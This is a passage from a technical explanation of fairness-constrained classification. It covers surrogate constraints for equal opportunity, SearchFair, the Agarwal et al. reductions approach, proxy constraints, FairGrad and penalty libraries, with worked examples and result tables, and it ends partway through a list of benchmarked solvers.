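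The method suits kernel machines such as the support vector machine. These models compute a score $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$, where $\phi$ expands the original features into a longer list that may include their products and powers. A kernel $\kappa(x, t) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(t)\rangle$ gives the inner products directly, so the software never has to write out the list. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the averages of $\phi(x)$ over the positives of each group, and let $u = u_A - u_B$. The mean score of group A's positives is $\langle w, u_A\rangle$, so the difference in mean scores is $\langle w, u\rangle$. The training problem becomes

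$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i \langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle\right) + \beta \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\langle w, u\rangle| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the factor of one half in the linear loss is absorbed into $\varepsilon$. The term $\beta\lVert w\rVert^2$ is a regularizer, which keeps the weights small and the model simple.

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the weight vector must be orthogonal to $u$. The model may then use any direction in feature space except the one that separates the average positive in group A from the average positive in group B. A developer can get the same result from standard software by subtracting that direction from the kernel:

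$$\tilde\kappa(x, t) = \kappa(x, t) - \frac{\langle \phi(x), u\rangle \langle \phi(t), u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

For a linear model on the original features, the constraint reduces to a change of features before training. The developer picks a feature $i$ for which $u_i$ is not zero, preferably the one with the largest difference, removes it, and replaces every other feature $j$ with

$$\tilde x_j = x_j - x_i \frac{u_j}{u_i}.$$

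The formula published by Donini and colleagues has the fraction upside down, as a conference reviewer suspected. Suppose positives in group A average 3 on income and 5 on savings, and positives in group B average 2 and 1. Then $u = (1, 4)$, and the single new feature is income minus a quarter of savings. It averages 1.75 among the positives of both groups, so every linear model that uses it gives both sets of positives the same mean score. With $k$ groups there are $k-1$ such conditions. Any algorithm that fits linear models can use the new features, and Donini and colleagues also used them with the lasso, which gives most features a weight of zero.

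### From equal means to equal rates

The linear constraint is useful only if groups with similar mean scores also have similar acceptance rates. Donini and colleagues give a condition for this. Let $\operatorname{sign} f(x)$ be $+1$ for an accepted person and $-1$ for a rejected one. A group's true positive rate is then one half plus half the mean sign among its positives, so the equal-opportunity gap is half the difference between the groups' mean signs. Replacing signs with scores introduces an error of at most

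$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g \in \{A, B\}} \left| \operatorname{mean}_{+,g}\left[\operatorname{sign} f(x) - f(x)\right] \right|,$$

where $\operatorname{mean}_{+,g}$ is the average over the positives in group $g$. It follows that

$$\left|\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left|\operatorname{mean}_{+,A} f(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{+,B} f(x)\right| + \Delta.$$

Donini and colleagues measured values of $\Delta$ between 0.02 and 0.06 on five real and two artificial datasets. The gap on those data could therefore be at most 0.06 when the mean scores are equal.

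However, nothing in the training problem keeps $\Delta$ small. Suppose four positives in group A have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, and four in group B have scores of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. Both means are zero, so the model satisfies the linear constraint at $\varepsilon = 0$. But the true positive rate is 3/4 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so the gap is 0.5, and $\Delta$ is also 0.5.

The constraint can also exclude a model with equal true positive rates. If the positive examples score 3, 3, 3 and −1 in group A and 1, 1, 1 and −1 in group B, both true positive rates are 3/4, but the mean scores are 2 and 0.5.

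Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, object that the condition on $\Delta$ is practical to check only after training, when it no longer helps. The condition is not convex, so adding it to the training problem would lose the advantage of the linear constraint. After training, anyone who can compute $\Delta$ can also compute the gap itself, so they don't need a bound.

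### The intercept and flexible models

Lohaus and colleagues show that the intercept has no effect on the linear constraint. Adding a constant $b$ to every score raises both groups' means by $b$, so the difference stays the same, but it can change which scores are above zero. In the example with scores of 0.1 and −0.3, adding 0.2 to every score changes the true positive rates from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/4 and 1, and adding 0.4 instead makes both rates 1. The gap goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0, while the difference in means stays at zero. The training algorithm can therefore choose the intercept that gives the lowest loss, regardless of its effect on the gap.

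Olfat and Aswani had noticed the missing cut-off three years earlier and called the relaxation fairly weak. They added a second constraint, which limits the difference between the variances of the two groups' scores. Groups whose scores have the same mean and spread are more likely to have similar shares above any cut-off. But the new constraint is not convex, so their algorithm solves a sequence of convex approximations and guarantees only a local optimum.

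The relaxation that Woodworth and colleagues propose for equalized odds also uses variances and covariances, but it stays convex. They require a score $R$ to satisfy

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, G)\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(R, Y)\operatorname{Cov}(Y, G),$$

with group membership $G$ coded as a number. Roughly, the score may be correlated with the group only as far as the label accounts for the correlation. For a linear model this is a single linear equation in the weights. It is equivalent to equalized odds when the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian, which a label with two values cannot be, so in classification it is generally a weaker requirement. Under squared loss, a developer can also fit the best linear model first and correct it afterwards with no loss of performance, in contrast to the failures of post-processing under exact equalized odds.

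Flexible models create a different problem for the linear constraint because they can satisfy it without changing any decisions. Suppose group B has 100 positives whose mean score is 0.5 below that of group A's positives. Adding 50 to the score of one already accepted positive in group B closes the gap. A simple linear model can hardly do this because changing its weights changes everyone's score, but a flexible model can adjust a few people's scores almost independently of the rest.

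Lohaus and colleagues observed the effect on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, American census data that record whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can fit very irregular boundaries, and limited the difference in selection rates between men and women. When the regularizer was weak, changing the tolerance did not affect the actual difference. Tightening the tolerance reduced the difference only when a stronger regularizer kept the model simple, so the difference depended mainly on the strength of the regularizer.

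### Counting only the misses

A surrogate can come closer to the false negative rate if it leaves out the people whom the model accepts. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, developed such a method at the same time as Hardt and colleagues were working on equal opportunity. They call unequal error rates disparate mistreatment. Their function for false negatives is

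$$g(x, y) = \min\left(0,\; \frac{1+y}{2}\, y f(x)\right),$$

which is zero for every negative and every accepted positive. For a missed positive it equals the score, and so measures how far below the cut-off the person falls. The constraint limits the covariance between this quantity and group membership:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i - \bar z)\, g(x_i, y_i)\right| \le c,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and $\bar z$ is its average.

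The intercept now matters, and a very high score for someone already accepted no longer has an effect. But a positive far below the cut-off still counts for more than one just below it. In the four-score example, group A has one miss at −0.3 and group B has three at −0.1. The missed scores sum to −0.3 in both groups, so if the groups are equally large, the covariance is zero even though the gap is 0.5.

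The constraint is also no longer convex, because the two groups' terms have opposite signs. Zafar and colleagues use convex-concave programming, which replaces the concave part with a linear approximation at the current parameters, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. Lohaus and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the best overall solution.

### Separate bounds above and below

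Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, split the limit $\varepsilon$ on the absolute gap into two constraints, requiring the signed gap to be at most $\varepsilon$ and at least $-\varepsilon$. They write the gap in selection rates as the share accepted in group A plus the share rejected in group B, minus 1. They then replace the counts with a convex function $\kappa$ for the upper limit and a concave function $\delta$ for the lower limit, which makes both constraints convex. The same construction works for equal opportunity if it includes only examples whose true label is positive.

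One pair of functions is $\kappa(f) = \max(0, 1+f)$, which never underestimates the count, and $\delta(f) = \min(1, f)$, which never overestimates it. Both can be far from the truth. If a model gives everyone the same score $c$ between −1 and 1, the real gap is zero, but the upper estimate is

$$(1 + c) + (1 - c) - 1 = 1,$$

and the lower estimate is $c - c - 1 = -1$. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not use the permitted gap itself as the limit on these estimates. They prove a relation between the estimates and the real gap, from which a developer can calculate limits that guarantee any chosen gap.

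Those limits can be impossible to meet. On an artificial dataset of 600 points, Lohaus and colleagues found that no linear model satisfied both constraints when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction. When they permitted no gap in one direction, no linear model satisfied both even with 1.95 permitted in the other. A real gap cannot exceed 1, so on these data the constraints could guarantee only limits that every classifier already meets.

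A more useful result from Zhang and colleagues is a check that a developer can run before training a group-blind classifier. The largest possible gap in selection rates comes from accepting exactly the people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group A. If this rule keeps the gap within the allowed limit, no constraint is necessary. Suppose a college may consider only whether an applicant's grades are high or low, and 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades. No rule can produce a gap of more than 0.03.

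### Searching for the right penalty

Lohaus and colleagues propose a method, SearchFair, that uses a surrogate to change the model but the real gap to decide when to stop. It trains a series of models by minimizing

$$\hat R(f) + \lambda\, S(f) + \beta \lVert f \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average hinge loss and $S$ is a convex approximation of the signed gap $\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B$. Because $S$ has no absolute value, raising $\lambda$ pushes the model steadily towards group B, past equality if the weight is large enough. The developer starts with one weight at which the real gap favours A and another at which it favours B, tries the midpoint, and keeps whichever half of the interval still contains the change of sign. Weights of 0 and 1 usually work as starting points. After ten rounds the interval is about a thousandth of its original width.

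The search needs a gap that changes continuously with $\lambda$. In the invented population of groups A and B, a penalty on the absolute gap does not behave this way: at a weight of 0.10 the gap jumps from 0.27 to 0. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under several conditions:

- The objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The squared norm ensures this when the other terms are convex.
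- The surrogate is bounded, and each person's score changes continuously with the model.
- The chance that a positive has a score of exactly zero is nil, and the data have a probability density.

The last condition rules out blocks of people with identical features, such as B's 0.4 cell, whose decisions would all change at once. If the gap is continuous and has opposite signs at the two starting weights, it must be zero somewhere between them. Even an inaccurate surrogate is enough for this argument if it moves the model far enough to reverse the sign of the gap.

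The theorem concerns the gap in the population, but in practice the search measures the gap on the training data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that rejects everybody has no gap, and the search may end close to such a model.

Lohaus and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, without using group membership for prediction. The next table shows the equal-opportunity gap and error rate on test data for four of these datasets, averaged over ten repetitions. The linear constraint comes from Donini and colleagues, and both methods had a target gap of zero.

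| Dataset and kernel | No constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair | Same decision for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.26, 16% | 0.22, 16% | 0.01, 17% | 0, 48% |
| CelebA, RBF | 0.16, 15% | 0.15, 15% | 0.02, 16% | 0, 48% |
| Adult, linear | 0.18, 19% | 0.11, 19% | 0.00, 24% | 0, 24% |
| Adult, RBF | 0.24, 18% | 0.17, 19% | 0.05, 20% | 0, 24% |
| COMPAS, linear | 0.24, 34% | 0.01, 46% | 0.01, 45% | 0, 46% |
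| COMPAS, RBF | 0.23, 33% | 0.19, 33% | 0.09, 38% | 0, 46% |
| Communities and Crime, linear | 0.55, 15% | 0.18, 21% | 0.14, 22% | 0, 34% |
| Communities and Crime, RBF | 0.65, 14% | 0.39, 16% | 0.30, 19% | 0, 34% |

The clearest result comes from CelebA, where the task is to predict from other recorded attributes whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph. With a linear kernel, SearchFair reduced the gap between women and men to 0.01 while adding one percentage point of error. The linear constraint left a gap of 0.22, even though it reduced the difference in mean scores to 0.03, compared with 0.38 for SearchFair. A developer who relied on the difference in means would therefore have chosen the model with the larger gap.

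The other results are less impressive. On Adult with a linear kernel, SearchFair reached a gap of zero, but with the same error rate as a model that gives everyone the same decision. On COMPAS with a linear kernel, SearchFair and the linear constraint both did barely better than such a model. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair left gaps of 0.14 and 0.30, although Lohaus and colleagues write that it always brings the measured gap very close to zero. That dataset covers fewer than 2,000 American communities, so the gap in training may not reliably predict the gap on new cases. The two remaining datasets provide little evidence. On a Dutch census dataset, the gap was already 0.02 or less without a constraint, and on German credit data, with only 300 test cases, all the methods performed about equally well. A method by Cotter and colleagues that keeps the true error counts in the constraint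 generally matched SearchFair.

Donini and colleagues had reported a gap of only 0.01 on Adult for their method, far below the 0.11 and 0.17 in the table. At least part of the difference comes from how the two teams chose their settings. Lohaus and colleagues picked the regularizer and kernel width with the highest accuracy. Donini and colleagues listed all settings that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy, then picked the one with the smallest gap. When Lohaus and colleagues repeated their tests this way, the linear constraint did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA and Adult with a linear kernel. They argue that this procedure makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of a simpler model reduced the gap. A developer who only wants a small gap may not mind, but the tolerance then no longer controls the result.

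### Closer approximations

Researchers who train neural networks have less reason to insist on a convex constraint, since the training problem is not convex to begin with. For the same reason, SearchFair's continuity theorem does not cover those networks. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, replace the count of acceptances with the average of

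$$\tanh\left(c \cdot \max(0, f(x))\right).$$

This function is zero for everyone with a score below zero and rises towards 1 above it, more steeply the larger $c$ is. In the four-score example, where the real gap is 0.5, it gives a gap of 0.002 for $c = 1$, 0.32 for $c = 10$ and 0.50 for $c = 30$. But a large $c$ makes training harder, because the function becomes almost flat except just above the cut-off. Padh and colleagues therefore recommend small values, although these still give too little weight to people with low positive scores.

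*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) also gives up convexity to fit the step function more closely. It constrains unfairness during training with smooth versions of the step, such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-f})$. The sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, so one extreme score cannot offset many ordinary ones as it can in a mean of raw scores. The paper also shows that the popular covariance constraint for demographic parity is a special case of the same formula, with a straight line in place of the smooth step.

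*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a neural network layer that exactly enforces limits on expected values, such as average outputs, both in training and in use. This gives a firmer guarantee than a penalty does, but only for averages. The method leaves out equalized odds because counting decisions would make the layer neither convex nor differentiable.

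*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) constrains the weights on training examples rather than the model's output. Boosting combines many weak models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. The paper limits the difference in total weight between group A's positives and group B's. This is intended to make each weak model treat the groups more equally, but the paper states that it gives no formal guarantee about the classifier's predictions.

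*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) studies Fisher consistency, the property that the best possible model under the surrogate is also the best under the original objective. In an experiment with unequal costs for the two types of error, a penalty weight of 0.9 reduced a support vector machine's equal-opportunity gap from 0.1273 to 0.0015, while the cost-weighted risk barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. With logistic regression on the same task, the gap reached zero at a weight of about 0.4, and larger weights raised the risk noticeably.

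## Solving the problem with multipliers and reweighted examples

SearchFair can find its penalty weight by bisection because it has only one. Three or more groups create several gaps, and each gap needs its own penalty weight. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that sets all the penalty weights automatically. It trains a series of ordinary classifiers on the same data, reweights the examples between rounds, and combines the classifiers. The constraint is still on the true error rates. The algorithm works with any training method that accepts example weights.

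### From constraints to prices

Let $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ be the true positive rate of group $g$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_*$ the rate among all positives together. For every group, the algorithm requires

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g(f) - \mathrm{TPR}_*(f) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TPR}_*(f) - \mathrm{TPR}_g(f) \le \varepsilon.$$

A group's true positive rate is the average decision (0 or 1) among its positives. The inequalities are linear in these averages, so Agarwal and colleagues write them together as $M\mu(f) \le c$, where the vector $\mu(f)$ lists the averages, each row of the matrix $M$ takes one difference, and $c$ lists the tolerances. Demographic parity and equalized odds also fit this form. Equal precision, which compares the share of true positives among the people accepted in each group, does not fit because the classifier determines who is included in the average.

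These constraints compare each group's rate with the overall rate rather than with the other groups' rates. One group can be $\varepsilon$ above the overall rate and another $\varepsilon$ below it, so two groups may differ by up to $2\varepsilon$. When there are only two groups, the largest gap allowed depends on their shares of the positives. Group A in the invented population has five ninths of all positives, so group B's rate differs from the overall rate by five ninths of the gap between the groups. The gap can therefore be as large as $1.8\varepsilon$, and a developer who wants it to be at most 0.10 would set $\varepsilon$ to about 0.056.

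Each inequality $k$ now gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$. Let $r_k$ be the amount by which a classifier exceeds the tolerance in inequality $k$, which is negative when there is room to spare. The Lagrangian is

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(Q),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the error rate on the training data. $Q$ is a randomised classifier, a list of classifiers with a probability for each, and it draws one of them afresh for every case.

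The problem then becomes a game in which one player picks $Q$ to make $L$ small and the other picks the multipliers to make $L$ large. The second player gains by raising the multiplier on any constraint that $Q$ violates, and does best with all multipliers at zero if $Q$ strictly satisfies every constraint. The algorithm caps the sum of the multipliers at $B$. Because $L$ is linear in the probabilities and in the multipliers, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. If $B$ is large enough, the classifier in that pair solves the constrained problem.

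### The classifier's move is weighted training

Suppose the prices are fixed. Accepting one more positive from group $g$ raises $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ by $1/(n p_g)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p_g$ is the share of them that are positive members of $g$. It also raises $\mathrm{TPR}_*$ by $1/(n p_*)$, where $p_*$ is the share of all examples that are positive. Let $\lambda_g$ be the price on group $g$ lying too high minus the price on its lying too low. Then missing a positive from group $g$ costs

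$$w_g = 1 - \frac{\lambda_g}{p_g} + \frac{\sum_{g'} \lambda_{g'}}{p_*},$$

compared with 1 for accepting a negative. The classifier's best move is therefore the classifier with the lowest weighted error, in which each positive has weight $w_g$ and each negative has weight 1.

In the invented population, $p_A = 0.25$, $p_B = 0.20$ and $p_* = 0.45$. A price of 0.10 on the gap between A and B is the same as a price of 0.18 on group B lying too far below the overall rate, since $0.18 \times 5/9 = 0.10$. This makes $\lambda_B = -0.18$ and $\lambda_A = 0$, so

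$$w_B = 1 + \frac{0.18}{0.20} - \frac{0.18}{0.45} = 1.5, \qquad w_A = 1 - \frac{0.18}{0.45} = 0.6.$$

These weights imply acceptance cut-offs of 0.4 in group B and 0.625 in group A, which match those from the rule for the best group-aware classifier at this value of the multiplier.

Unlike the method that uses group-specific cut-offs, the reduction never estimates anyone's probability of being positive. It passes the weighted examples to a learner, such as logistic regression or a decision-tree method, which searches its own family of models. The reduction therefore also works for restricted and group-blind families, where the group-specific cut-offs are not available.

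If the multiplier on the gap rises above 0.25, the weight $w_A$ becomes negative, and missing a positive from group A lowers the total loss. Most software does not accept negative weights. Agarwal and colleagues get the same effect by changing the label. At a multiplier of 0.30, the learner trains on group A's positives as negatives with a weight of 0.2.

### Raising the prices round by round

The algorithm keeps a score $\theta_k$ for each constraint, starting from zero. In every round it turns the scores into prices,

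$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

trains the classifier $f_t$ that is best at those prices, and then updates the scores:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\, r_k(f_t).$$

This is the exponentiated-gradient update. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the multipliers change, and the 1 in the denominator represents the part of their maximum total that is not assigned to any constraint. The update increases the share assigned to a violated constraint and reduces the share assigned to one satisfied with slack.

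The next table shows six rounds on the invented population, with a limit of 0.10 on the gap, $B = 1$ and $\eta = 1.5$. It combines the four multipliers into one multiplier on the gap. A negative gap means that group B has the higher true positive rate.

| Round | Price on the gap | Middle cell accepted | Gap, A minus B | Average gap so far | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A's | 0.51 | 0.51 | 19.0% |
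| 2 | 0.15 | B's | −0.13 | 0.19 | 22.0% |
| 3 | 0.11 | B's | −0.13 | 0.08 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0.07 | A's | 0.51 | 0.19 | 22.0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | B's | −0.13 | 0.13 | 22.6% |
| 6 | 0.17 | B's | −0.13 | 0.08 | 23.0% |

In round 1 all multipliers are equal, so opposite constraints cancel and the result is the unconstrained classifier. Its large gap pushes the multiplier above 0.10, the classifier switches to favouring group B, and the multiplier falls again. The individual classifiers never converge, but their average over the rounds does, so the algorithm returns a randomised classifier that draws one of the six models for each applicant.

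After each round, the algorithm checks how much each player could gain by switching to its best response to the other's average strategy. The multiplier player's best response is to put the whole allowed total on the most violated constraint, or to set all multipliers to zero if no constraint is violated. Finding the classifier player's best response takes another weighted training run, so each round needs two runs. The algorithm stops when the larger of the two gains is at most $\nu$, a tolerance that the developer chooses. In the example, the larger gain is 0.033 after six rounds.

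Agarwal and colleagues prove that with $\eta = \nu/(2\rho^2 B)$ the algorithm stops after at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2 B^2 \log(|K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. Here $|K|$ is the number of inequalities, which is four for two groups, and $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of $r_k$ that any classifier in the family can produce. The number of constraints matters little, since going from 4 to 40 only raises the logarithm from 1.6 to 3.7. Halving $\nu$ quadruples the bound. In the invented population $\rho$ is 0.61, and the bound for $\nu = 0.033$ is about 2,200 rounds, so it can be very pessimistic.

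When the algorithm stops, the training error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best randomised classifier that meets the constraints, and no constraint is exceeded by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$. For $B = 1$ the second guarantee is useless, because it allows a violation above 1 and no rate can be off by more than 1. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 requires a budget $B$ above 100, and the bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of $B$. The small budget is enough in the example only because a multiplier of 0.18 enforces the limit, and a developer would not know that value in advance.

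The proof assumes that each training run finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression and boosted trees, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments, minimize a surrogate loss instead, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately. The guarantee also applies only to the training data, and a separate theorem covers new cases.

### Why the result is a mixture

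When the multiplier is exactly 0.10, two classifiers for the invented population tie. Both reject A's 0.6 cell. One also rejects B's 0.4 cell and has a gap of 0.27, while the other accepts that cell and has a gap of −0.13. Neither meets a limit of 0.10, but drawing the first with probability 0.575 and the second with probability 0.425 meets it exactly, with an error rate of 22.7%. This is the optimum found earlier, in which the lender accepted 170 of the 400 people in B's 0.4 cell. The draw affects only those 400 people, because the two classifiers make the same decisions about everyone else.

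With non-convex models such as neural networks, the game may have no equilibrium with a single model. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, give a small example in which every best reply lies at a corner of the permitted region and every corner violates a constraint. An equilibrium with mixtures of models still exists under mild conditions.

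A mixture of hundreds of neural networks would be impractical to run, but Cotter and colleagues prove that $m+1$ models are enough for $m$ constraints. They measure the error and constraint violations of every model from training, then use a linear program to find the best probabilities, most of which are zero. For the six rounds above, the program would assign probability 0.36 to the unconstrained classifier and 0.64 to the other. The gap would be 0.10 and the error rate 22.8%, slightly better than the plain average.

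### Grid search for a single model

A developer who cannot justify randomized predictions may accept some loss of accuracy, or a small violation of the constraints, to get a deterministic classifier. Agarwal and colleagues propose a grid search that trains one classifier at each of a range of fixed multiplier values and keeps the one with the best combination of error and gap. This works because every classifier in the equilibrium mixture minimizes the sum of error and weighted constraint violations for the same multipliers.

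For two groups and equal opportunity, the grid has one dimension because one number determines both groups' weights. The weights' changes from 1 are equal in size and opposite in sign when multiplied by $p_A$ and $p_B$. For example, weights of 0.6 and 1.5 differ from 1 by 0.4 and 0.5, and $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.20 \times 0.5$. Each further group adds a dimension. With 20 values per dimension, two groups need 20 training runs and four groups need 8,000. Agarwal and colleagues thought a three-dimensional grid would take too much computation.

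A grid of multipliers can also miss the best deterministic classifier. In the invented population, accepting both middle cells gives a gap of 0.11 and an error rate of 23.0%. No multiplier produces this classifier, because group A's middle cell is no longer accepted above 0.083 and group B's is accepted only above 0.10. The smallest gap at nearby multipliers is 0.13 in group B's favour, with an error rate of 25.0%. Fixed multipliers produce only the classifiers at the corners of the convex trade-off curve, and good deterministic classifiers can lie just above it.

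### True counts for the prices, surrogates for the gradients

Training a neural network from scratch in every round takes a lot of computation, so most methods for networks alternate between a small gradient step on the network's parameters and a small step on the multipliers. The parameter step needs a differentiable surrogate for the true positive rate, because the rate's own gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the multiplier step also uses the surrogate, the method enforces the limit on the surrogate rather than on the rate itself.

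Cotter and colleagues point out that only the parameter step needs a gradient of the constraint. The multiplier step needs only the constraint's value, which can be computed by counting. Their proxy constraints therefore use a surrogate to update the parameters and the true rates to update the multipliers. A multiplier stops rising once the true rates satisfy its constraint, even if the surrogate still shows a violation.

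The two players now have different objectives, so the usual theory of the game no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues use a more elaborate multiplier update and prove a slightly weaker guarantee. The resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, and its loss is close to that of the best model that satisfies the stricter surrogate constraints. For their gradient algorithm, this guarantee requires a convex loss and convex surrogates, so it doesn't cover neural networks. They still recommend running the algorithm on networks and using the linear program to choose among the models it produces.

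They tested the idea with linear models on the Adult data. The constraint required the true positive rates of women, men, black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models during training, and the linear program reduced these to three. The table gives the error rate on test data and two of the four ratios.

| Method | Models | Error rate | Women | Black people |
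|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both steps | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both steps, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy constraints | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy constraints, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the surrogate alone pushed the rate for black people well above the overall rate, which the one-sided constraint permits, and added more than a percentage point of error. Proxy constraints kept the rate near the limit and, after the reduction, matched the error rate of the unconstrained model. But they left no margin, so the ratios met 95% on the training data but fell slightly short on the test data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, reduce such shortfalls by setting the multipliers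 on a separate sample.

### FairGrad

*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) trains a single model instead of a mixture. For each small batch, it uses the predictions the network has just computed to measure how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, and adds 0.01 times that difference to the group's multiplier. The multipliers determine the example weights, and the network takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. For equal opportunity, the weights follow the same formula $w_g$ as in the reduction. A nonzero tolerance requires two multipliers per group instead of one. The extra computation is small and does not grow with the size of the network, and a developer only has to replace the loss function in an existing program.

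FairGrad allows negative weights, which several earlier reweighting methods exclude. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that some problems requiring equal error rates across groups have no solution without them. The group-blind lender from the invented population also needs them to reach exact equal opportunity. This requires a multiplier of 0.89 on the gap, which makes a missed positive count as 5.4 errors in group B and −2.6 in group A. With weights kept at zero or above, the multiplier could not exceed 0.25, and the gap could not fall below 0.11. The negative weight trains the model to reject qualified people in group A. Maheshwari and Perrot connect this to "levelling down", in which a method achieves equality by making some or all groups worse off, and suggest a looser tolerance as a partial remedy.

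Keeping only one model also has a drawback. In the six rounds above, a method that returned its latest classifier would end with a gap of 0.51 or −0.13, depending on when it stopped. A network trained in small steps changes more gradually, but Maheshwari and Perrot acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee and that a fair solution may not exist in the model family.

In tests on ten datasets, no method was best on all of them. FairGrad usually had the smallest differences between groups, and in most cases its accuracy was within two percentage points of the unconstrained model's. The measure of unfairness in these tests is the average distance of each group's rate from the overall rate. With two groups, that average is at most half of the gap between them, so the published figures look smaller than equal-opportunity gaps from other papers.

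### Penalty libraries

A simpler option is to add a penalty to the loss and leave its weight fixed. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, provide a library of such penalties for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. One type measures the relative violation,

$$v_g = \left|\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\mathrm{TPR}_*} - 1\right|,$$

with predicted probabilities in place of decisions so that the penalty has a gradient. For the unconstrained classifier on groups A and B, true rates of 0.96 and 0.45 against an overall 0.73 would give violations of 0.31 and 0.39. The division prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking every group's rate in proportion.

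A second type of penalty is based on the distance between the model's predictions and the closest fair set of predictions. Finding that set adds a small optimisation problem to each training step, but Buyl and colleagues found that ten iterations approximate its solution well enough. A violation penalty moves all the scores it covers in a group by the same amount, whereas the distance penalty can move some people's scores more than others'.

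On four datasets, both types of penalty reduced violations of equal opportunity with little loss in ranking quality, and the distance penalty did better. As with other penalties, a developer has to find the weight by trial and error.

### Batches with few positives

Gradient methods estimate the rates from small batches, and a small group may have few or no positives in a batch. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data and 20% of its members are positive. A batch of 100 examples then contains two of its positives on average, and about 13% of batches contain none. With exactly two, the measured true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the measured gap averages about 0.25 even if the true rate is 0.5 in every group.

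This noise tends to cancel over many batches when a multiplier is used, because the multiplier adds up signed differences. A penalty on the absolute gap adds up errors of both signs, so it penalises the model for gaps that do not exist. Buyl and colleagues note that the violation measured on batches is a biased estimate of the true violation. Cotter and colleagues consider penalties on violations incompatible with efficient training on small batches, because even checking whether a constraint is violated takes a pass through the whole dataset.

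Maheshwari and Perrot trained linear models on CelebA under equalized odds with batches of 8 to 2,048 examples. FairGrad reached a fair model at every batch size. Results varied somewhat less with large batches, which they recommend. The test provides little evidence about rare groups, since CelebA is large and its two groups are women and men. They warn separately that the method may become unreliable when a group has only a few examples.

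The fairness layer in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* has the same problem when the trained model is used, because it adjusts predictions one batch at a time. Enforcing the limit on small batches can restrict the model too much. The paper therefore lets individual batches break the limit and guarantees only that the average violation converges to at most the tolerance as the number of batches grows.

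Sampling from each subgroup when drawing batches also helps. The experiments in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) do this with batches of 32 to 1,000 examples and reweight the results to get unbiased estimates of the constraints. For equal opportunity, a developer would have to sample by both group and label, since a batch with equal numbers from each group can still include very few positives.

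### Recent benchmarks of constrained solvers

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared four general-purpose constrained solvers with ordinary training and with a fairret penalty. A small neural network predicted from census data, without race as an input, whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people.

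All four solvers handle the constraint in their own way:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) uses multipliers and adds a penalty on the squared violation.
- SSL-ALM also adds a term that pulls the parameters towards a running average of their past values.
- The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the loss when the constraint holds on the current batch, and a step to reduce the violation when it does not.
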